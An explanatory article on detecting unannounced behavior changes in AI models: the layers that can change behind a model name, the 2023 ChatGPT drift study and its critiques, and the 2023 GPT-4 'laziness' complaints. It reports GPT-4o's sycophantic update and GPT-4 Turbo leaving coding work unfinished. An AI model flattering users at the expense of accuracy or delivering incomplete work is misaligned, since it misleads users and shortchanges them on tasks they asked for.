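# How users and outside researchers detect unannounced behavior changes in AI models

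## What can change behind a fixed model name

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Most people reach these models through a product with a stable name, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. The company can keep that name for months or years while it retrains the model, rewrites its instructions and replaces the software and machines that run it. Sometimes it announces the change. A change is silent if the company says nothing about it, or publishes a note too general for anyone to connect with their own conversations. Since 2023, users and outside researchers have sometimes noticed silent changes before the company explained them.

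Working out what happened in such a case is hard, partly because the model is only one of several parts that produce an answer.

### The path of one request

Suppose a company sells an assistant called Quill. A tenant whose boiler stopped working two weeks ago attaches her lease and asks Quill to write a letter to her landlord. She has liked the similar letters it wrote for her before.

Her message first reaches the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, sets its options and runs its tools. The harness combines it with the lease and the earlier conversation. If Quill's engineers save money by passing on only the first ten pages of an attachment, the letter will miss the repair clause on page fourteen, and she will conclude that the model has become careless. Real harness changes can be as ordinary as a new default. OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* on October 30,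 2026 that its hosted agents would now condense long sessions in the background unless the developer turned that off.

The harness places the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, before the tenant's message. If the provider adds the line "keep answers short", her one-page letter shrinks to two paragraphs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company used a system prompt update on January 22, 2026, to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Such edits are quick because they need no training. When a GPT-4o update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier model.

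Default settings can also change. The important one in recent models is reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers. If Quill's default drops from high to medium, the model may stop checking the notice period against the dates in the lease. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally lowered a third, "Extended", which people choose when they want more thinking, and restored it on February 4.

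A router may then decide which model answers. The word "gas" in the tenant's message might trip a safety filter, for example, so that a smaller model writes her letter. OpenAI has used a router in ChatGPT to switch to particular models when a conversation shows signs of acute distress. Since March 2026, ChatGPT has also switched paying users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Material the user didn't write can trigger a switch too. Anthropic explains in its help pages that the safety checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also review memory, files and web search results.

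The request now arrives at the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model. Quill's engineers might store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantization), and the model might then occasionally get the sum of unpaid rent wrong. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list quantization among the changes providers might make quietly, along with switching to lighter models at busy hours. They present these as possibilities and don't claim to have found a provider doing them. Providers do announce some changes to this layer. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* reported that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster for API customers with its weights unchanged. Bugs in this layer can also change behavior. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed one in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers for the model.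 It had degraded image understanding in two models that were three days old.

The last thing that can change is the weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and that most people mean by "the model". Companies change them through post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. OpenAI first fine-tunes a pre-trained base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals affect how the model behaves. If Quill's makers add a reward for warmth, the tenant's firm letter may become apologetic. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training,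 without changing its name.

In all six cases the tenant sees a worse letter from Quill, and usually she can't tell why from the letter. Chauvin and colleagues, who test models from outside, don't try to separate the causes because, they say, any systematic difference can break an application or a piece of research, whatever its cause.

### Apps and APIs

The tenant uses a consumer app. A developer who builds a product on the same model uses an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and controls much more than the tenant does.

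| Where a change can enter | What the app shows its user | What the API lets a developer control |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The finished answer | All of it, if the developer writes the harness; less with a hosted one |
| System prompt | For current Claude models, Anthropic publishes one version and leaves others unpublished | The developer's own instructions; Anthropic's app prompts do not apply |
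| Default settings | In Claude, Anthropic offers an effort menu with the default marked | The effort level; if the developer sets none, Anthropic applies the model's default |
| Routing | In ChatGPT, the active model's name, if the user asks | On recent Claude models, whether another model answers after a refusal |
| Serving stack | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Weights | A model name | A choice between a snapshot and an alias |

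A snapshot is a model version that the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. OpenAI released the alias on May 5, 2026 and had pointed it at a different model four times by October 7. Google has offered "auto-updated aliases" for Gemini.

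Aliases and snapshots are easy to confuse because providers name and describe them inconsistently. OpenAI's entries refer to "the chat-latest snapshot", although the model behind that name changes. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to the most recent dated version, while the nearly identical `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* dates this switch to the 4.6 generation and calls the belief that the newer names can point to different versions over time "a common misconception".

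A snapshot's behavior can also change. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and configuration behind a model ID fixed, but it reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It acknowledges that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. If a stable ID starts to act differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. Calling a snapshot, known as version pinning, therefore rules out one cause of behavior changes, probably the biggest, but developers still need to test for the others.

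In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handled some prompts differently in the company's apps than through the API. Classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In the apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts instead. Through the API, flagged prompts were refused unless the developer had switched on a fallback. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the substitution in a separate log event but not in the answer text. People testing Fable 5 that way had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that API developers can recognize a refusal by a field in the otherwise normal response that gives the reason for stopping.

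### Different answers with no change at all

If the tenant sends the same request twice within a minute, she'll probably get two different letters, even if the company hasn't changed anything.

The main reason is sampling. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score, $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different word in the opening line can lead to a different letter.

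Answers often vary even at temperature 0, where they should repeat exactly. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent identical prompts at that setting and got distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% from the open model llama3.1-8b. The wording mostly overlapped, with average similarity of 0.89 and 0.97 respectively on a scale where 1 means the same set of words. When they raised the temperature to 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer and similarity fell below 0.52.

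The leftover variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that results vary mainly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. The number of users' requests in a batch depends on traffic, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's traffic can alter the tenant's letter. The popular explanation, that a graphics chip's many cores finish in random order and add things up differently each time, is mostly wrong according to the paper, because a model's normal calculations give the same result every time on exactly the same batch.

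Hardware also contributes to the variation, since successive requests may run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities for possible next tokens) kept fluctuating around their averages. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several chips and batch sizes and found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided.

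Engineers can remove the batch effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added Thinking Machines Lab's remedy to SGLang, a program for serving models. But customers can't see whether a provider has applied such a remedy, and they can't always set the temperature to 0 either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts no custom temperature.

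A single odd answer is therefore weak evidence of a change. Suppose an unchanged assistant fails a certain kind of question one time in ten. Someone who asks ten such questions has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure, and if it comes after a good week, it will look like a decline. Chauvin and colleagues treat two services as equivalent if, for every prompt, they have the same distribution of responses. Under this definition, a change is a shift in how often different answers appear, and detecting it requires many answers from before and after.

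### Capability and behavior

A change in a model's answers may reflect a change in its capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, or only in its behavior, which is what it does when someone actually asks. In 2023, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tied this distinction to how companies build models. Capabilities come from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap, happens regularly, and can bring out or suppress a capability. Behavior should therefore change a lot while capability mostly stays the same. The essay disputed a study of ChatGPT's models in which GPT-4 seemed to have lost its ability to recognize prime numbers. According to the essay, GPT-4 had only switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite".

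In the Quill example, the apologetic letter is a change in behavior if the tenant can still get a firm one by asking for it. But her old request no longer works, and a developer who serves thousands of customers with a fixed prompt has the same problem on a larger scale.

The 2023 picture is also out of date. On January 29, 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and reported gains on math and science tests, but kept the name GPT-4o. Seven more months of knowledge is hard to describe as a change of manner. An alias can also switch to a different model. A change in reasoning effort fits neither category well, because the weights stay the same but the service may stop solving problems that need longer thought, at least until the user finds the setting and raises it.

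### How silent a change can be

Providers vary in how much they tell users about updates. 9to5Google (2025) observed that the Gemini app did not signal Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On November 5, 2024, OpenAI told ChatGPT users only that it had updated GPT-4o mini and which plans were affected. Its August 12, 2024 note on GPT-4o is longer but hardly more useful. It opens with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then says that OpenAI would like to tell users exactly how the responses differ but is still researching how to measure and communicate these differences. A note can therefore be vague because the provider doesn't know how to describe a change, as well as because it chooses not to.

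In a note dated March 16, 2026, OpenAI promised fewer teaser phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". Users could check for that change, so it was announced in a meaningful sense. The two changes from 2024 count as silent here because users could not have recognized them from the description. Timing also matters, since OpenAI's note on the accidental cut to Extended thinking has the date of the repair rather than the date of the cut.

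Release notes are hardest to classify when they describe what the company intended. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI wrote that subtle changes had made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The update also made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A week later, OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. But a fuller note might not have warned anyone about the flattery, because OpenAI's evaluations before launch had missed it.

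## ChatGPT between March and June 2023, and later repeated tests

By mid-2023, many GPT-4 users were convinced that it had become worse. Some believed OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs, which the company denied. A study by three Stanford and Berkeley researchers then seemed to prove the users right. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT, the same questions, and many of the answers changed. Researchers still cite the study as early evidence of behavior drift, a measured difference over time in how a service answers the same inputs.

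### What the 2023 study measured

The researchers tested March and June snapshots of each model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI openly labeled the snapshots as different versions, so the study measured the difference people would notice if OpenAI moved them from one to the other, for example by changing which snapshot an alias pointed to. It did not detect a change within a single snapshot.

The researchers sent each question as a user message, kept the default system prompt, and set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness. The paper covers seven tasks, including a mathematics task with two parts.

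| Task | What counts as a success | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct answer | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct count | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answer | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Any answer | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
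| Questions needing several Wikipedia facts | Exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| Programming (50 problems) | Code passes tests as delivered | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | Up 2 points | Up 2 points |

The table shows improvements as well as declines. GPT-3.5 improved on both mathematical tasks while GPT-4 got worse, and GPT-4 improved greatly on the Wikipedia questions.

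In the prime test, the researchers asked the model whether numbers such as 17077 are prime, and told it to think step by step before answering yes or no. In March, GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average, listing possible divisors and then giving a verdict. In June it averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so the instruction raised its score by 24 points in March and had almost no effect in June.

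The happy-number task showed the same pattern. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1 (13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1). In June, GPT-4 skipped the intermediate steps and nearly always answered 0 or 1.

The researchers labeled every response to the sensitive questions by hand. A service is not supposed to answer these questions directly, so the fall in GPT-4's share of direct answers from 21% to 5% was an improvement in safety. GPT-4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training), answering 78% of the questions under that attack in March and 31% in June. But its refusals became less informative, shrinking from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology.

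The programming problems came from LeetCode, a practice site with an automatic judge. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers submitted the responses unedited. In June, both models put three backquote marks before and after the code. A chat window can use those marks to display the code in a box, but they cause an error in Python.

### Testing the objections against the revised paper

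In the AI as Normal Technology essay cited earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the first version of the paper, which covered only four tasks. Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, and their additions let readers check each objection.

The original prime test used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite." Narayanan and Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers, and from the results they concluded that GPT-4 had only changed its usual guess.

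The revised test adds 500 composite numbers, and its results for the June version of GPT-4 support the critics. That version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It was right about nearly every composite but only about 2.4% of the primes, which averages to the reported accuracy of 51.1%.

The March version is harder to judge. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on the balanced test, and GPT-4 scored 84%. However, the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Neither team reports this calculation, and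 it doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but it shows that a model with very little skill at testing primes could score 84%.

The written reasoning is also inconclusive. For 19997, the March version listed every divisor it needed to try, then said that none divided it evenly, but showed no divisions. Chen and colleagues checked its reasoning on eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted the same kind of answer as pretending to check.

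The second objection was that the programming test penalized formatting and did not evaluate the code itself. Chen and colleagues largely accept this in the revised paper. Once they removed the extra text, GPT-4 solved 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 46% to 48%. The apparent decline in programming was entirely due to the extra text. Chen and colleagues reply that ignoring the instruction to return "the code only" is still a problem. This is true for a developer whose software runs the output directly, since the change would have suddenly broken a working product.

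The same objection applies to GPT-4's biggest gain. The Wikipedia questions ran through LangChain, a software framework that required each reply to be in a particular format. In one example, the March version correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but LangChain couldn't read the reply and returned an error. Better formatting therefore probably explains much of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8%. The revised paper added an equally strict test, in which GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalized the first letter.

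Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the paper had found changes in behavior and no loss of capability. The revised happy-number results mostly support them. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June, so the two versions did about equally badly when neither worked through the problem. The big difference came from whether the model wrote out its steps when asked. The study did not try other wordings that might have led the June version to do so.

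One result fits their account less well. GPT-4 followed three simple formatting instructions about equally well in March and June, with changes of 4 points or less. But when the researchers combined two of them, asking it to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, its success rate fell by 24 points between the two months. The June version could follow each instruction alone, so its trouble with the pair looks more like a lost ability than a new tendency, though a different prompt might have fixed it.

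The revised paper therefore shows large changes in behavior but does not establish whether GPT-4 had become less capable. It also does not support the theory that OpenAI deliberately degraded the model, and Zaharia confirmed to the critics that he and his co-authors were not suggesting this. Narayanan and Kapoor mention another explanation for the complaints, that people notice more of a chatbot's limits as they use it more.

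The choice of tasks affects how large the drift looks. ChatLog, an earlier project that automatically recorded ChatGPT's responses over time, found that most shifts on common benchmarks were under 5%. Chen and colleagues say they wanted to show that substantial drift exists on simple tasks, not to assess ChatGPT overall. Their results don't measure how much better or worse the average user's answers became.

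### One API name, two months apart

In a later comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) kept the API name constant. They studied whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a suggestible user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. In one, the user says elevators keep stopping on the floor he was thinking of. Graders looked for four helpful behaviors in each reply, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

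The team had modeled its test on the benchmark SpiralBench, and it compared its results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's from mid-August. Both rounds used the API name `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful, and by October that ratio had about reversed.

A GPT-5 snapshot graded this comparison. Human graders also scored the October conversations, giving helpful behavior 5.05 points per turn and harmful behavior 1.95, a ratio of only 2.6 to 1. The direction of the October result is therefore reliable, but its size depends on the grader. A change in the test is less likely to explain the difference between rounds, because GPT-4o, tested the same way, gave about the same results in both.

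`gpt-5-chat-latest` was an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. The change seems to have been an improvement. The researchers couldn't tell from two readings when it happened, whether it came in one step or several, or which update caused it. Hourly API monitoring can at least narrow down the date.

Tests through an API may also miss what happens in the app. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same conversations through the API and by hand in ChatGPT. GPT-4o scored 7.40 for harmful behavior in ChatGPT and 12.70 through the API, under the model name that OpenAI offered for evaluating the ChatGPT version. Someone who tracked only the API would have had a poor estimate of GPT-4o's behavior in ChatGPT, even without any drift.

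### Drift under a fixed snapshot

Pinning a snapshot should prevent the kind of surprise that Kirgis and colleagues found, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a case where it didn't fully work. The study tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas in many different wordings, using 1.35 million requests, to measure how much the form of a yes-or-no question affects the verdict. One of the models was the snapshot Claude Sonnet 4.6.

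A measure of Sonnet 4.6's preference for whichever option came first shifted by 0.091 over seven weeks. This comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions, with the model's thinking turned off. The amount of reasoning the model did when it could set its own level was even less stable. Huang collected the data for the maximum reasoning setting about two weeks after the data for the other settings, and some of the drift occurred in between. Huang therefore treats any difference between those settings as partly an effect of time.

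The cause could be the software around the model, with the weights unchanged as Anthropic promises. A researcher's own tools can also create apparent drift. Huang intercepted requests from command-line clients, which let people use these models from a terminal, and found that the clients add text. With everything optional switched off, the Claude client still sent 136 characters of system instructions and a 369-character note about the user's environment. OpenAI's Codex added about 1,072 tokens describing its tools. If a researcher tested a model through the API in June and through one of these clients in August, the added text could look like a change in the model. Huang's seven-week comparison used the same route throughout.

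### Testing an unchanged model against itself

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that researchers can't say how large a difference must be to count as drift until they know how much an unchanged model varies from one test to the next. He compares this to checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice, weighing an object of known mass, and then stating the smallest difference the scale can detect.

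Part of the answer comes from ordinary statistics. If two versions each answer *n* questions and succeed at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference between them is about

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If a model has not changed, two test results will still differ by two standard errors or more about one time in 20. For GPT-4 on the sensitive questions in the 2023 study, the formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points, so the 16-point drop is 3.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8% is only about two standard errors. Once the researchers had removed the extra text, GPT-4 solved nine more of the 50 programming problems in June than in March. That difference is just under two standard errors, too small to conclude that the June version was better at programming.

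The formula assumes that each question is independent and that the grading is correct. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings, which breaks the first assumption, so he treats the six versions as one unit. The grading is often wrong when another model does it. Kaplan addresses this with a null test, in which the researcher runs the complete procedure twice on the same model and checks that the measured difference is close to zero.

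On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Most of the 27% must therefore reflect a difference between the versions. Kaplan calls these figures the closest published counterpart to his null test, and notes that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues reported how small a change they could have detected.

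This check matters more for some models than for others. Huang sent identical prompts again after days or weeks and got the same answer 98.8% of the time from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% from GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, because its changed answers nearly canceled out. On the medical exam in the 2023 study, GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Huang's repeat tests are slightly weaker than a true null test, since a provider could have changed something during the interval. Running the two samples back to back avoids that problem.

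Kaplan also checked that his test responds to real changes. He trained two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and measured their tendency to seek resources, accept human oversight and refuse harmful requests. The null test gave zero, as expected, and the procedure could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation, so asking more questions improved precision more than using a better grader did.

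Kaplan also found two ways to miss a real change. In a preliminary run that covered seven traits, the overall score did not change even though individual traits did. And harmful training had little visible effect on the model that could reason before answering until 90% of the training data was harmful. When he turned the reasoning off, the same model shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. These were deliberate changes to two small models, so the exact thresholds may not apply to commercial services. But an outsider who tested only a service's default reasoning setting could miss a change that other users would encounter.

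### An effect that fell to exactly zero

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) infers a silent update to GPT-4o from an experiment in which GPT-4o acted as a judge. A null test can't help if the equipment fails between two measurements, which may have happened here.

In the experiment, a program chose at random among 11 ways of prompting another model, such as "solve step by step" or "use analogies". GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a standard prompt. The program then raised the weight of a prompting style that won, making it more likely to come up again, and lowered the weight of one that lost. Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones. The measure compares $w_V$, the weights after training on visual tasks alone, with $w_{T \to V}$, the weights after training on text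 tasks first:

$$\gamma_{T \to V} = \frac{\lVert w_{T \to V} - w_V \rVert}{\lVert w_V \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the two sets of weights are identical. In May 2026, eight repeats gave values from 0.738 to 1.741, with an average of 1.176. In June, Liu ran the experiment again with the same snapshot name, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and got exactly 0 all eight times. Liu writes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update."

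A simpler explanation is that the weights never moved, for example because GPT-4o's replies didn't arrive or the program couldn't read them and skipped the update. The program chose prompting styles at random, so a working judge should have left the two sets of weights at least slightly different, even if it had no preferences.

Liu's other results support the same conclusion. With the model qwen-plus as judge, 25 of 30 repeats gave zero and the average across all 30 was 0.187, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. When DeepSeek's model judged its own answers, 29 of 30 repeats gave zero and the other gave about 1.0. The repeats came out either at zero or near the full effect, which looks more like a procedure that sometimes fails than like judges with weaker preferences. In a separate analysis, Liu discarded a GPT-4o run with equal weights and zero accuracy, calling it a data artifact.

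The effect also came back on June 27, when Liu ran the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI. Five repeats averaged 1.254, with no zeros. Liu's earlier requests in May and June had gone through api2d, a proxy service that passes them on to the model. Liu takes the new result as confirmation that the earlier zeros came from version drift. But if OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it must also have reversed the change within weeks, or the change must have affected only requests that came through api2d. A fault in the proxy or in Liu's program would explain the zeros without either assumption. The proxy might also have sent the requests to another model, which would be an unannounced change, but not one made by OpenAI.

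The paper is also inconsistent about whether anyone checked the result directly with OpenAI. It lists an "official API replication" through DMXAPI as completed, but its limitations include that official replication was not attempted. Its very small p-value shows that the May and June results differ, which is already obvious from the numbers, but not why they differ.

A few comparisons with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer against a blank one, would have helped distinguish these explanations. A judge whose preferences had changed should still pick the correct answer, but a failed connection would have produced no verdict.

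## GPT-4 called lazy in late 2023

When the next wave of complaints about GPT-4 began in November 2023, nobody had saved a set of earlier answers to compare with. OpenAI had launched a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, on November 6. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) described it as more capable than GPT-4 and better at following instructions. It cost a third as much as GPT-4 for input tokens and half as much for output tokens. Developers could try it by requesting `gpt-4-1106-preview`, but OpenAI switched ChatGPT users to it itself. *Generative AI as Development Platform* noted that GPT-4 Turbo "now underpins ChatGPT". Most people, including OpenAI's social media staff, still called it GPT-4.

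The complaints were mainly about unfinished work. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes users who got bad or incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. Often the model wrote the first line of a function and then a comment such as "implement method here" instead of the code. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, wrote in November that his "anecdotal testing" suggested the complaints might be true. According to CIO Dive, he found that the model still knew how to do the tasks but prompted users to do the work themselves. Other complaints had little to do with laziness. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, mentions Reddit users who asked for a short summary and got an essay.

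### No update since November 11

OpenAI responded on December 8 through ChatGPT's account on X. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduces the posts. In the first, OpenAI acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", wrote that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional", and said it was looking into a fix. Nagpaul, writing in Fortune, mistakenly credits these words to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The posts carry the handle @ChatGPTapp, and CIO Dive also names the official ChatGPT account as their author.

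OpenAI's statement and the complaints can both be true. In December, people were judging a model that was about a month old and comparing it with their memory of the previous one. OpenAI made a similar point in a second post, which said that the model might do worse on a subset of prompts and that customers and employees might need a long time to notice. It was not suggesting that the model had "somehow changed itself" since November 11.

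Suppose the old model left 2% of long coding requests unfinished and the new one left 6%. A programmer who makes two such requests a day would get an unfinished answer about every eight days instead of every 25. She would need several weeks to be confident of a pattern, and someone who uses ChatGPT only for recipes would never see that pattern.

The same arithmetic helps explain how OpenAI could have missed the problem. In a post the next day, the company said it tests new models offline and in A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one. It then decides whether the new model is an improvement for real users. A model can do better overall in these tests and still be worse at long coding tasks.

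OpenAI didn't say what it had changed on November 11, five days after the launch. Its statement referred only to "the model", so it didn't rule out later changes to ChatGPT's system prompt or harness. Some complaints may also have come from users who had become harsher judges of an unchanged model.

### The winter-break test

Even if OpenAI changed nothing after November 11, the model's input may have included a new date each day. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers often add the current date to the system prompt so that the model can answer questions about time. Science Times (2023) attributes a version of the theory that the date made GPT-4 lazy to a ChatGPT user, Mike Swoopskee, who suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

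Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea and posted his results on December 11 (preserved in Willison 2023). Through the API, he repeatedly asked GPT-4 Turbo to complete code for a machine learning task without using libraries. One system prompt gave the month as May and the other as December. The 477 May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 December answers 4,086, a difference of about 5%. His t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than once in four million experiments.

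The effect was still small. Lynch's figures imply a gap of about 5.2 standard errors, which means that individual answers typically varied from their average by around 630 characters, about three times the 212-character gap. A randomly chosen December answer would be shorter than a randomly chosen May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the date had no effect. Lynch measured only length, and an answer can be 5% shorter without leaving anything out.

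Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, disputed the result. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he pointed out that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers aren't normally distributed, which he said made the t-test invalid. He ran a different test and found no significant difference. His objection to the t-test is probably not decisive, because the average length of 477 answers tends to be close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not.

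Arawjo's failure to reproduce the effect matters more. Science Times quotes an update in which he still couldn't reproduce it "at N=240", which could mean 240 answers per month or 240 in total. If Lynch's gap was real and answers varied as much as they did in Lynch's test, a test with 240 answers per month would miss the gap only about one time in 20, so Arawjo's failure would seriously weaken Lynch's claim. A test with 240 answers in total would miss the gap about one time in four, so the failure would be weaker evidence against it.

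But even a reliable gap between May and December would not have proved that winter caused it. Almost any edit to a system prompt can shift a model's answers a little, and Lynch tried only two months and one task. Two later studies tested a much wider range of dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models with the dates of 2024 and found that accuracy varied with the date but showed no seasonal pattern. On multiple-choice questions, the median correlation between accuracy and the time of year was 0.02. Dates that helped one model were no more likely than chance to help another.

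*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) removed all randomness from six open models and changed only the date. The text of the final answer changed in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. One small Llama model was especially sensitive to January dates, while for two other models the year mattered most. Neither study included GPT-4 Turbo or looked for shorter answers in December, but both make it plausible that Lynch had found a quirk of one model with two particular prompts. Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the 2023 drift study, told CIO Dive that the difference was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance". With 954 answers, the difference is unlikely to come from an unlucky sample, but an accidental effect of the wording is quite possible.

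The theory also fits the timing badly. The complaints started in November, and measurements from the following April show the problem continuing in spring.

### The January model and Altman's claim

On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released another preview of GPT-4 Turbo, `gpt-4-0125-preview`. OpenAI said in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that it completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". This was the clearest admission that users' complaints had some basis, although OpenAI published no figures and gave no cause. Nield pointed out in *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* that the fix applied only to the GPT-4 Turbo preview.

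On February 4, Altman announced an update on X and wrote that the chatbot "should now be much less lazy". He gave no measurements either, and OpenAI did not respond when Nagpaul asked for comment.

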